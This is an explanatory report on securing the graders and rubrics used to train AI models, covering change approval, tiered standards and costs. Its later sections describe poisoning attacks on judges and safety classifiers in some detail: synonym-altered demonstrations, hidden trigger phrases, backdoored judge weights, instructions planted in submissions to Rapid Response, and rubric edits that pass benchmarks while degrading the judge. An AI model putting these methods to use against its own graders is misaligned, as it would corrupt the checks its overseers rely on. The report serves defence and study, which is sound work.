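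An approver needs to see test results for the complete standard as it would run, because reading a change doesn't reveal its full effect. A reviewer can often follow what a software patch will do by reading each line, but a set of demonstrations can teach an unintended rule even when every label looks right. Two edits that are harmless separately can also be harmful together.

Even an approver who knew the grader's verdicts perfectly wouldn't know what a model will learn from them. Training can produce answers unlike any in the reference set, including some that nobody thought to test because no model had written them yet. Approval should therefore expire. The board might approve a new rubric for the next 500 weight updates, then check what the trained model now writes before extending the approval.

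### Whose approval should count

Configuration control requires somebody's approval but doesn't settle whose.

One argument for a single central owner is that rubric items interact, so somebody has to read the entire standard to notice conflicts, such as one item rewarding brevity while another rewards completeness. A single owner can do that, decide quickly and be held accountable for the result. When five people approve every edit, each may assume that another has read it closely. But a sole owner could also do more damage than any other insider.

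One reason to require several approvers is that people who run a training job are often under pressure to show rising scores, and loosening a criterion is an easy way to raise a score. A safety team that doesn't run the training has less reason to want the criterion loosened. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring consent from several people, called multi-party authorization, to change training datasets, update the algorithms that filter them, or put new models into production.

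Researchers who study secret loyalties have made a more specific proposal for a model's constitution, the written principles used in AI feedback. Only the alignment team could edit the text, every edit would need approval from several parties, and many other employees could read it. Restricting edits to one team reduces the number of accounts an attacker could steal to change the text, but without outside approval that team would have sole control. Employees who read the text could object to a sentence that favoured the chief executive, but they would probably miss a coded phrase that somebody had trained the grader to recognise.

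A safety team's approval may add little more than a delay if its position in the company doesn't make it independent, for example if the head of training sets its budget and can overrule it. The same is true if executives have this power, and several published proposals would bind them by the same access rules as everyone else. One way to do this is to give no executive an account that can apply a change. An executive could still overrule the safety team, but only in writing, with a copy to somebody outside the executive's control, such as an independent director.

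The best argument for letting users choose is that their values differ and the default isn't neutral. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, into four groups. About 54% fell into the two groups with traditional values, yet the judges and reward models in the study leaned strongly towards secular values. The respondents aren't a sample of any product's users, but a company that refuses to let users choose still picks values for them, perhaps without knowing which ones.

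User choice needs limits because some choices harm other people. If a user asks for brief answers, only that user goes without the detail, but helping someone poison a neighbour's hedge harms the neighbour. Training on one user's preference could also change the model for everybody else. A company that trains on such preferences should therefore show each one to the model being trained as well as to the grader, so that the model learns to be brief when a user asks for it and not with everyone.

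What a model learns also affects people who will never vote on its rubric. Publishing the standard at least lets them object to it, and users caught one of the changes to Grok because xAI had made the prompt public. The main argument against publication is that it makes a standard easier to game. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data-filtering algorithms confidential because an attacker who understands a filter can write poisoned data that passes it. A company could publish its rubric and keep its reference set secret. Publishing the rubric probably gives away little to the model being trained, which gradually learns what the rubric rewards anyway.

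### What developers and the EU have committed to

Published commitments on insider access mostly concern a model's weights. *Frontier Model Security*, an early policy statement by Anthropic, calls "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI and compares it to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called ASL-3. It said their more than 100 security controls, including tighter change management and two-party authorization for access to weights, were meant to protect the weights.

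Anthropic's policy on ASL-3 at about that time covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic has since revised it, reaching version 3.1 in April 2026. Another company could copy every control on model weights and still let one engineer rewrite a judge's rubric.

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, counts sabotage by models, as well as by people, as an insider threat. Companies that sign agree to run background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights, train staff to report insider threats, isolate models in sandboxes, and check training data for signs of tampering, or to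 use other measures that meet the same objectives. The chapter's list of security measures doesn't include having a second person approve changes to training data, prompts or grading criteria.

The code goes further on visibility. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a report specifying how the model should behave, including its principles, their order of priority, and its system prompt. The report must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which would include use as a grader. Later versions of the report need a changelog. The regulator receives this information, but the public doesn't necessarily, and the code doesn't specifically require the rubrics that graders used in training.

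The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for owning a model's systemic risks, for overseeing how the company manages them, and for providing independent assurance. A company could divide responsibility for its grader the same way, with an owner who proposes and defends the standard, a manager who oversees the process, and an auditor who reports to the board.

### A floor, an adjustable part and a menu

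The arguments for a central owner, several approvers and user choice conflict mainly when one party has to control the whole standard. A company can avoid most of the conflict by dividing the standard into three tiers:

| Tier | At the gardening company | Who may propose | Who approves | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Poisoning and chemical hazards; paid promotion of a brand | Any employee | The owner, the safety team and someone outside both | Next training run |
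| Adjustable | Rubric, demonstrations, selection program, judge model, reward function | Any employee | The owner or a deputy, and the safety team if safety verdicts move | Next daily release |
| User | Length, tone and units of measurement | Each user | Nobody, within a fixed menu | Next call |

In the floor and adjustable tiers, proposers can't approve their own changes. If the owner proposes a change, the deputy takes the owner's place as an approver. An AI agent can propose changes under its own account, but its approval doesn't count. A release program applies every change, so no proposer or approver needs direct access to the live standard.

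A sentence in the judge's instructions can't serve as the floor. Hong and colleagues' reversed demonstrations led their grader to favour more harmful answers, and a sentence in the same prompt might not have prevented that. The floor has to be a separate check whose input contains no demonstrations and no user settings. A static reward model is a natural candidate, as long as nobody supplies it with examples. Ordinary code then combines the results:

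score = −10 if the answer fails the floor check, and A + U otherwise

A is a score from 0 to 8 under the adjustable standard, and U is a score from 0 to 2 for fit with the user's settings. The code rejects values outside these ranges. Suppose somebody reverses all the demonstrations, so that A + U is 10 for an answer that recommends killing weeds with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, and 0 for one that warns against it. The mixture releases chlorine gas, so the answer recommending it fails the floor check and scores −10. The average of the two scores is −5, which gives the dangerous answer an advantage of −5 and the warning an advantage of +5. Training therefore moves the model away from the dangerous answer, whatever the demonstrations show.

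The ranges also prevent users from reversing the order of two answers, whatever settings they choose, if one is more than two points better under the adjustable standard. This holds only if A and U come from separate calls to the judge, since a user's text could otherwise influence both. Grading an answer would then take three calls instead of one, which would add substantial compute to a large training run.

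Examples can't override the floor, but a dangerous answer may still pass its check. If the check misses 2% of dangerous answers, those answers can earn up to 10 points, and training will favour whatever wording got them through. The check will also fail some good answers, so the list of prohibitions should be short. When every answer to a prompt fails, they all score −10 and have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

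### One request through the system

Customers complain that the assistant recommends pesticide for every greenfly problem. A support worker proposes a new rubric item: "Prefers household remedies to shop-bought pesticides." The system records the request, classes it as a change to the adjustable tier, and assigns it to an engineer for analysis.

The engineer runs the judge on the 200 reference pairs with the old rubric and then with the new one, repeating each run to allow for noise, and 17 verdicts change. In 14 of them, the judge now prefers soapy water or picking the insects off by hand, as the support worker intended. In the other three, it prefers a homemade spray of bleach and vinegar, a problem that wasn't obvious from the new wording. The floor check should fail those answers, but it misses some, so the engineer doesn't rely on it. The engineer changes the item to "Prefers removing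 pests by hand or with water, where this is likely to work". In a second test, 13 verdicts change, none involving a dangerous mixture.

The engineer who rewrote the item is now one of its authors and can no longer approve it. The request goes to the owner, and also to the safety team because the original wording had changed safety verdicts. Both approve it by 2 p.m., for 500 weight updates. The release program applies it at 5 p.m., and the training job starts using it at the next saved checkpoint, so that each stretch of training between checkpoints uses a single standard. On Tuesday morning, someone who wasn't involved in the change compares the judge's logged input with the approved text, reads 50 newly graded answers, and closes the request.

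### An emergency and its review

At eleven on Saturday night, an alert shows that answers about greenfly have become much shorter. The on-call engineer finds that many tell the customer to pull up the infested plant and throw it away. The judge has been giving these answers full marks because pulling up a plant counts as removing the pests by hand. No answer in the reference set suggested doing this, so neither the engineer who tested the item nor its approvers had any warning.

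The on-call engineer can act alone only to pause the training run, or to restore an earlier approved baseline and resume training. Neither action introduces a standard that nobody has reviewed. New wording needs a second person even in an emergency, and it expires after 24 hours unless the board approves it. The baselines that one person can restore should exclude any that the company withdrew because of a fault. Otherwise, an attacker could use the emergency procedure to bring back a rubric with a known weakness.

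Pausing a grader that filters messages to customers either blocks every message or lets every message through, so the owner has to decide in advance which is safer. For a gardening assistant, blocking messages and showing "Please try again later" for a few hours is probably acceptable.

An emergency change is still subject to control. NIST recommends that the board review it as soon as is practical, and its commentary on CM-3, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes in the process. On Monday, the gardening company's board asks whether the emergency was real, whether the engineer stayed within the permitted actions, and which scores the faulty item affected. The engineer explains what happened but doesn't vote. The board confirms the old rubric as the baseline, sends the greenfly item back to the support worker,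 and adds to the reference set several pairs about pulling up plants.

Because the emergency route skips the usual approval, the owner should count how often people use it. If the same team declares an emergency every week, either the usual approval is too slow or someone is avoiding it.

### What approval costs

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend slow people down enough to prevent companies from adopting them. The delay and expense depend heavily on which changes need approval. Suppose a team changes its criteria 20 times in a 40-hour week, each request takes ten minutes to write and 20 to review, the wait for a decision is four working hours, and staff time costs $100 an hour.

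If all 20 changes need approval, the paperwork takes ten hours a week and costs $1,000. The waiting is worse if each change depends on the result of the one before, because 20 waits of four hours add up to 80 hours. That is twice the working week, so the team could make at most ten changes a week.

Most of those changes are probably experiments. Suppose 14 of the 20 are trials on a separate copy of the grader, whose scores nobody uses for training or release decisions. These can be exempt, provided the copy has no credentials for the live system. Of the remaining six, five are ordinary and one affects safety, with two approvers who each spend an hour on it. The weekly total is then

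(5 × 30) + 10 + (2 × 60) = 280 minutes

which is about four hours and 40 minutes, or $467. The team can carry on with its trials while it waits for decisions, and live training continues under the older, approved standard.

Testing every change costs little if each test is small. Running 200 reference pairs five times takes 1,000 comparisons, so testing a week's 20 changes takes 20,000. At an assumed fifth of a cent per comparison, that costs $40 a week. Running the full steerability test of 30,000 comparisons on every change would cost $1,200 a week, so the team should save it for a new judge model or prompt template.

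With the exemptions, staff time for approval costs about $24,000 a year. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, hasty changes would cause 12 hours of bad grading a year. If approval prevented all of it, the process would pay for itself once an hour of bad grading cost more than $2,000. A training run on 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each would reach that figure in computing costs alone. A small team that uses its judge only for internal benchmarks might never reach it, and could reasonably settle for one colleague's approval and a good version history.

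That calculation assumes that approvers read what they approve. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters by planting known malicious samples, and an owner could test approvers the same way. Every month or two, somebody would submit a subtly harmful edit that the release program will refuse to apply even if it is approved. If approvers catch four of six planted edits, the best estimate is that approval stops two-thirds of such changes, and the break-even cost of an hour's bad grading rises from $2,000 to $3,000.

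## Checking supplied examples for poisoning

Poisoning means planting examples that make a model give answers its owner doesn't want. A poisoned demonstration can corrupt the grader even if an approver read it and agreed with its label before admitting it to the pool. The person who adds it may not be the attacker, since a reviewer might copy it from a customer's conversation or from a dataset that somebody else has altered.

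At the imaginary gardening company, a bad example could take any of these forms:

| Kind of bad example | What it might look like | Would a second labeller object? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped label | The pair marks advice to mix bleach and vinegar as the better answer | Usually |
| Altered text with a correct label | Somebody changes a few words, and the better answer still wins | No |
| Hidden trigger with a correct label | Several winning answers end with the same harmless phrase | No |
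| Honest examples chosen to mislead | Every pair is genuine, but somebody kept only those in which the brief answer won | No |

Tests that flip labels openly, like those of Hong and colleagues, cover only the first row. Researchers call altered text and triggers "clean label" when a human labeller would still judge every label correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to sort published attacks.

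### Altered wording and hidden triggers

The experiments described here tested poisoned examples in text classification and reasoning tasks, not grading, so applying their results to AI graders is an inference. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave language models five labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, followed by a new item. Their method, ICLPoison, kept every label but changed up to five words or characters in each example, or added up to five tokens (fragments of text), choosing the changes that most disturbed a model's internal calculations.

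The open model Llama2-7B classified film reviews with 88.6% accuracy when given clean examples, but only 18.5% when synonyms replaced some of the words in those examples. Random labels lowered accuracy only to 82.1%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so the model must have mostly picked the wrong one or given an answer that was neither. A grader's owner would notice nonsense answers much sooner than reversed verdicts.

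GPT-4 lost about 10 points on average over five datasets. On film reviews, it lost 2.6 points with random labels and 13.6 with synonyms, so an approver who checked only the labels would have missed the more harmful change.

He and colleagues also tried two defences. A filter can score how improbable a text is under a language model and reject high scores, but the synonym versions averaged 6.66 against 5.48 for clean reviews, which is a small gap. Paraphrasing the examples with GPT-4 restored Llama2-7B's accuracy to 80.2% when the attack had added stray tokens, but only to 52.1% when it had substituted synonyms. Paraphrasing could also spoil clean examples that teach style, because if it lengthens the brief answer in every pair, the examples no longer teach brevity.

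A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) added the same ordinary sentence to some of the negative film reviews among the demonstrations, which were all correctly labelled. Models then tended to classify a positive review as negative if it contained that sentence. The method, ICLAttack, can also use the prompt's format as the trigger. It succeeded 95.0% of the time on average across three datasets with OPT, a family of open models, and barely changed accuracy on clean text.

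The equivalent for a judge would be a phrase that makes almost any answer win. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained might produce the phrase by chance, earn a high score and learn to repeat it. A program can search the pool for phrases that recur with one label, but it would miss a grammatical structure, which Zhao and colleagues also used as a trigger. That trigger worked 71.7% of the time on average.

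Newer work suggests that some models resist this attack much better. In *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025), ICLAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on only 7.2% of film reviews and 11.8% of news items. Even these figures may overstate the attack's effect, since GPT-4o misclassified about 10% of news items without a trigger. Size alone doesn't explain the resistance, because the largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, followed the trigger every time. GPT-4o is now old, so an owner would have to repeat the test on the judge in use.

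Ren and colleagues propose diluting the poison with clean examples. They assume that the model learns the real task and the attacker's rule at the same time, and derive a limit on the attack's chance of success:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ 1 / (R + 1)

R measures how strongly the demonstrations favour the real task over the attacker's rule, and each clean example multiplies it by some factor. When R is 1, the limit is 50%. If that factor were 1.5 (an invented figure), six clean examples would raise R from 1 to 11.4 and lower the limit to 8%.

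The defence added clean examples, half of which resembled the suspect demonstrations and half of which the model classified confidently. On open models, it cut the attack's success by 29 points on average, but one small model's accuracy on news fell from 69.3% to 58.6%. An owner who has plenty of clean examples could also use them instead of the suspect pool.

### When bad examples reach the weights

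An owner can remove poisoned demonstrations from the prompt, but once a grader has trained on poisoned data, deleting the data doesn't repair its weights. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a judge on about 100,000 graded answers. They inserted a rare word into 1% of the answers, or roughly 1,000, and raised those answers' scores to the maximum. They also trained a second model to put that word in every answer, and its average score from the judge rose from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5.

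The damage depended on what the attacker controlled. With 10% of the data poisoned, an attacker who could only plant text that already deserved top marks raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3. An attacker who could also set the scores raised it from about 1.4 to 3.0, and one who could choose which examples to poison raised it from 1.5 to 4.9.

Giving the worst-affected judge five demonstrations with reasons barely helped, lowering the score from 4.9 to 4.65. Averaging its weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same base model lowered the score to 1.6. Tong and colleagues reject defences that rewrite the judge's input, because a judge has to assess style and rewriting could be unfair to honest answers.

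If 1% of a pool of 200 demonstrations is poisoned, two examples are bad, and a random draw of five would include at least one of them in only 5% of calls. A pool is therefore safer than training data poisoned at the same rate, unless a program multiplies the bad examples before the draw.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) exploited that kind of multiplication in safety classifiers, which act as graders when they filter messages. They attacked Rapid Response, a framework that, according to the paper, Anthropic uses in its ASL-3 safeguards. When someone finds a new way past the classifier, a language model writes variants of it, and the developer retrains the classifier to recognise them. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in the submitted attacks that made the model write harmless text of their choosing. This text then entered the training data labelled "unsafe".

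Each submission produced about three variants, so 18 submissions supplied about 1% of a 6,000-example training set. After retraining, the classifier LlamaGuard 4 blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law when the attacker targeted that subject, and every multiple-choice question when the attacker targeted that format. In another version of the attack, the classifier learned to treat a harmless topic as a sign of safety and missed 96% of harmful requests that mentioned that topic.

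A language model that inspected submissions before the variants were written missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, about two of the 18 would get through. Replacing the model that wrote the variants with one trained to ignore planted instructions cut the false alarms on law from 98% to 0%. But the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapts to do better. Putting similar text directly into the training data, without variants, also made the classifier miss harmful requests.

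### How few flipped labels are enough

The number of labels a person can flip is a poor measure of their influence. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an annotator who can change which answer in a preference dataset is marked as better, but not the answers themselves. They calculated the fewest flips needed to train a reward model towards a chosen target.

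They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. Φ is a table with one column for each pair, recording how its two answers differ on every feature. If d is the list of label changes in some obvious attack, any other list ζ produces the same reward model when

Φζ = Φd

The attacker can therefore search for the smallest ζ that satisfies this equation. Measured in flips, it can't be smaller than

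‖Pd‖₂² / ‖Pd‖∞

P removes the part of d that has no effect on the reward model. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of Pd, and the denominator is the largest absolute value of any entry of Pd.

Suppose the only feature is brevity. In 90 of 100 pairs the two answers differ by one unit of brevity, and in the other ten they differ by five. An obvious attack flips 30 of the small-difference pairs that the brief answer won. Flipping six of the large-difference pairs has the same effect, because 6 × 5 = 30 × 1. The formula gives 2.65 / 0.44 = 6, so fewer than six flips would not have the same effect.

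A person limited to six labels could thus have the effect of 30 by choosing which pairs to label. Assigning pairs at random removes that choice, and six random pairs would include only 0.6 large-difference pairs on average. The bounds assume that the features stay fixed during training, that the attacker can see the whole dataset, and that labels can change by fractions, so real attacks will require somewhat more or fewer label changes.

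The result concerns a reward model's training data, but the simplified grader in *In-Context Reward Adaptation* also gives each label more weight when the two answers differ more. Random assignment therefore probably makes sense for demonstrations too.

### What a random draw protects

Suppose the gardening company's pool holds 200 demonstrations, ten of them poisoned, and the judge draws five at random for each call. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n:

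P(at least one poisoned) = 1 − C(190, 5) / C(200, 5) ≈ 22.8%

P(three or more poisoned) = [C(10, 3) × C(190, 2) + C(10, 4) × 190 + C(10, 5)] / C(200, 5) ≈ 0.087%

Poisoned examples form a majority in only about one call in 1,155. If the program can draw the same example twice, the chance of drawing no poisoned examples is (190/200)⁵, or 77.4%, using a formula in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). The chance of drawing at least one is then 22.6%, almost the same as when repeats aren't allowed.

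A minority of bad examples can do damage. When He and colleagues altered a random 10% of their pool of examples, Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell by more than seven points. If each prompt had five independently drawn examples, 41% of prompts would contain at least one altered example, but only 0.9% would contain a majority of them, and those prompts could account for less than one point of the loss. In that case, most of the harm must have come from prompts with only one or two altered examples.

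Choosing demonstrations by similarity removes much of the protection of a random draw. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that picks the examples closest in meaning to the new case, which improves accuracy and stability. But suppose the ten poisoned examples are all about weedkiller, and the pool has only two sound ones about it. When a customer asks about weedkiller, the program picks five of those 12, so at least three must be poisoned. For that question, the chance of a poisoned majority rises from 0.087% with a random draw to 100%, although 95% of the pool is still sound.

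The company could choose two examples by similarity and three at random from the rest. If both similar examples are poisoned, there is an 11.7% chance that the other three include another poisoned one. That is a large improvement, but it gives the judge fewer relevant examples. The limit of two examples per account would also help.

### Checking contributors and labels

Requiring contributors to sign in identifies the account that admitted an example, but not who wrote its text. When reviewers' corrections become demonstrations, that text may come from a customer. The problem is harder for Rapid Response, which is designed to learn from attackers' inputs and so can't limit submissions to trusted people.

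Per-contributor limits have to count whatever the system makes from a contribution. Huang and colleagues needed 18 submissions out of 900. A limit of 1% per account would allow nine, so two accounts could supply all 18.

Several independent labellers can catch swapped labels. If each makes a mistake 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If one of three labellers is malicious, a single mistake by either of the others lets the bad label win, which happens 19% of the time. With five labellers, one of them malicious, this falls to 5.2%. Three copies of the same language model don't count as three labellers, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Using several labellers doesn't help against altered text or triggers, because everyone would agree with the label.

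Correctly labelled examples can still mislead if they are chosen selectively. Suppose a judge makes as many errors in favour of brief answers as thorough ones, and a reviewer corrects only the errors that favoured thoroughness. Each correction is accurate, but together they teach the judge to prefer brevity. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all published work on poisoning covers attacks that insert or replace text, and they described poisoning by deletion as understudied.

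The owner can look for this by comparing the chosen examples with the candidates they came from. If the brief answer won in half of the candidate pairs but in 14 of the 16 chosen ones, random selection would produce 14 or more only 0.2% of the time. But the owner has to think of checking brevity, and checking 100 unrelated features at the same threshold would raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. A simpler approach is to have a program choose at random from the approved candidates and to keep the rejected ones for an auditor.

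### Removing examples to see what changes

In a leave-one-out test, a tester removes one example and measures how the verdicts change. Removing a training example requires retraining the model, so researchers often use influence functions to estimate the effect without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied these estimates to a spam classifier's 4,147 training emails, some of which had wrong labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the dataset faster than checking at random. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) also ranks examples, by how much each one affects the model's error on that same example, so that people can review the most likely mistakes.

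Deliberate poisoning can defeat this test because several examples may push in the same direction. Suppose four of a judge's five demonstrations are bad, and three bad ones are enough to reverse its verdict. Removing any one bad example leaves three, so the verdict doesn't change and each example looks harmless. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) found much the same with 20 poisoned pictures in an image classifier's training data. Only two ranked among the 190 most influential, and many still looked ordinary when the researchers retrained the model without them one at a time.

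Measuring how examples affect each other can work better. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that poisoned pictures strongly influenced one another while clean ones did not. A defense based on this difference separated every poisoned picture from the clean ones in each task tested. But the attack depended on links between the poisoned pictures, so other attacks may not leave the same pattern.

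Demonstrations are much easier to test because testing them requires no retraining. Removing each of 64 examples in turn and grading 200 reference pairs takes 12,800 comparisons, or about $26 at the assumed fifth of a cent each. Testing every possible pair of removals would take 403,200 comparisons and cost about $806. The company would do better to remove all the examples from one account, import or topic together. Even this test will miss a hidden trigger unless the reference pairs happen to contain it.

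### Voting over separate groups

An owner can also limit the effect of bad examples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides training data into groups that share no examples, trains a classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote, so a bad example can corrupt only one classifier. In tests on handwritten digits, the method guaranteed that at least half of the verdicts would stay the same even if someone inserted more than 500 images. On a harder set of colour photographs, the same guarantee held for only nine inserted images.

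The same reasoning applies to demonstrations if the owner runs the judge once per group. Suppose a votes favour the winning answer and b favour the other. One bad example can move one vote across, which reduces the lead by two. The verdict therefore withstands p bad examples as long as

a − b > 2p

Suppose 200 demonstrations are split into 40 groups of five, and each group produces one vote. A verdict of 31 to 9 withstands ten bad examples, because they can flip at most ten votes, which would reduce the 22-vote margin by 20. A verdict of 30 to 10 withstands only nine, and a verdict of 21 to 19 withstands none. The guarantee also covers hidden triggers that work only because of the poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition for training data.

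The arithmetic depends on how the program assigns examples to groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes assignment by a hash, a number computed from an example's content. Altering an example's text can change its hash and move it to another group, which affects two groups instead of one. Assigning examples by permanent serial number avoids this. The judge must also give the same verdict whenever it receives the same input, or random variation could also change votes.

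The gardening company might do better to group its examples by reviewer, with one group for each of the twelve. Each vote would then depend on a single reviewer, so a reviewer who added 50 bad examples could spoil only one vote. A verdict of 10 to 2 would withstand three corrupt reviewers. The votes would be less reliable if some reviewers had never corrected an answer about weeds.

Voting does not correct a faulty rubric that every group shares. It guarantees only that the verdict matches the one the clean examples would have produced, which may itself be wrong. Forty calls per verdict would also raise the cost of a million comparisons from $2,000 to $80,000, so the company might use voting only for safety questions and a random sample of the rest.

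Voting can help even when there is too much poisoned data for the guarantee to apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train OLMo-1B, a small language model. In the worst of six cases, the attack's success rate fell from 47.0% with a single model to 1.9% with a vote among 20 models. These models generated text rather than grading it. All voting methods rely on poisoned examples being few, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, but they may make up a large share of the examples on a narrow topic.

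### Comparison with a grader that sees no examples

Another check is to grade the same cases with and without demonstrations and look at where the verdicts differ. Demonstrations are meant to change some verdicts, so the owner first has to learn which differences are normal.

Suppose the demonstrations usually change 12% of verdicts, but after a new batch of examples they change 30% of verdicts on weedkiller. With 50 reference pairs on that subject, the company would expect six changes and see 15, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With only ten pairs it would see three, and chance would produce three or more about 11% of the time. The company therefore needs enough reference pairs to detect such a shift on each subject where a bad verdict could hurt somebody.

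The comparison assumes that the grader works properly without examples. The judges that Tong and colleagues poisoned had the fault in their weights, so they would have favoured the trigger with or without examples. A grader may also judge badly without examples, which is often why the owner added them.

### Screening and minority preferences

Many of these checks look for examples that disagree with the rest, but honest people with unusual needs also supply such examples. Suppose one customer in ten gardens where water is scarce and prefers advice that lets the lawn go brown in summer. If three random customers label each pair and the majority decides, the chance that at least two share that preference is 2.8%. That is also the chance that at least two of three labellers are wrong when each makes a mistake 10% of the time, so the vote removes the minority's preference as effectively as it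 removes errors.

Comparing the grader with one that sees no examples has a similar bias, because it treats the grader's existing values as normal. Ghate and colleagues found a secular leaning in judges, so examples from people with traditional values could look suspicious simply because they changed the judge's judgments.

The objection is right about any screen that deletes examples for being rare. When a disagreement flags an example, the company should instead hold it back until somebody has checked where it came from and how it affects the verdicts. If the contributor is genuine and the example doesn't weaken a safety judgment, the company should keep it. The company should also record how many examples the screen removes from each group. If the screen removes 4% of all examples but 30% of those from dry regions, it needs changing.

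The company could keep the example without applying it to everyone by offering "dry garden" as a user setting with its own demonstrations and telling the trained model which setting applies. Customers in dry regions would get the advice they prefer without outvoting anyone, and an attacker who posed as one of them could affect only answers given under that setting. The floor check, which uses no demonstrations, would still apply.

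A small group's pool is easier to take over, though. If only four people contribute dry-garden examples, two colluding accounts can supply half of them. The company may have to pay a few more gardeners from dry regions to label examples before it can safely let the group set its own standard.

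## Testing a rewritten rubric before it is used

A rubric has no label for a second person to check, so the methods that catch poisoned examples do little against a badly rewritten rubric. Companies usually have a colleague read the new wording, and they run the judge on a benchmark to see whether it still agrees with human preferences. Al Masoud and colleagues describe this benchmark test as a common way to evaluate a judge. Ding and colleagues showed that an edit can pass both checks and still make the judge much worse in the domain where people use it.

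### An editor who can change only the wording

In this threat model, an editor can rewrite the rubric but can't change the judge's weights, the questions or the answers being compared. At the imaginary gardening company, any of the eight engineers who can edit the rubric could be this editor. The organisation tests its judge on a benchmark, then uses it in a target domain and assumes it will do equally well there. The editor has some labelled cases from both the benchmark and the target domain.

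Let A(R, D) be the share of verdicts on dataset D that match trusted labels when the judge uses rubric R. Changing R to R′ causes rubric-induced preference drift if two conditions hold:

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

Here τ is the smallest loss that counts as drift, and ε is the largest drop on the benchmark that the organisation will tolerate. If τ is three points and ε is one, an edit that loses five points on the target and half a point on the benchmark meets both conditions, whatever the editor intended.

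To find such edits, Ding and colleagues had a language model rewrite the rubric many times and kept the versions that did well on the benchmark and badly on the target. They drew four benchmark–target pairs from five collections of human preferences and measured the results on 1,000 new cases each from the benchmark and the target. The judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model.

| Benchmark | Target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Loss on target |
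|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 points |
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 points |
| SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 points |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 points |

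After the edit, the judge's agreement with human labels on RMB, a test set for reward models, fell from five in six cases to little better than chance. Its benchmark accuracy rose by two points, so an approver who saw only the benchmark would have thought the edit improved the judge.

Changing the judge model didn't remove the problem. Ding and colleagues gave the same rubrics to two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, and target accuracy fell in all eight combinations, by between 2.1 and 21.7 points. When they repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the original judge, target accuracy fell for every judge on every pair. They describe the safety results of that run as mixed, but they were measuring the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. Accuracy on RMB had started well above benchmark accuracy, so a large loss could narrow the gap.

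### Wording that reviewers preferred

Reading the rubrics didn't expose the problem either. In blind comparisons, two language models and human reviewers all tended to prefer the biased rubrics to the originals. The evidence is limited because there were only 30 comparisons per reviewer or model in each setting, and one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, had written the biased rubrics. But the human reviewers, who had no part in writing them, showed the same preference.

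Under the original helpfulness rubric, which is widely used, the judge must consider depth, creativity and level of detail, and must not let length influence the verdict. Under the biased version for real-world questions, the judge must emphasize accuracy, relevance and doing exactly what the user asked, treat unrequested information as a fault, and favor the shorter answer when two are nearly tied. Each rule in the biased version is defensible on its own, but together they shift the judge's preference from completeness to brevity.

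The biased safety rubric for RMB looks just as responsible. It rates a refusal that explains why a harmful request is wrong as less safe than a plain refusal, on the grounds that any detail might help somebody do harm. If RMB's annotators usually preferred refusals with an explanation, this rule could account for much of the 27.9-point loss. That is a guess, because Ding and colleagues did not test the rules one at a time.

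In one example, a user asks an assistant whether it cheats at games. The first answer says no and explains that cheating is unfair to other players, while the second only says no. The human label and the judge's original verdict both favoured the first answer. Under a biased safety rubric, the judge chose the second because it engaged less with the question. Neither answer could have hurt anyone, so the rubric had led the judge to treat a difference in style as a safety issue.

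### How the drift reaches a trained model

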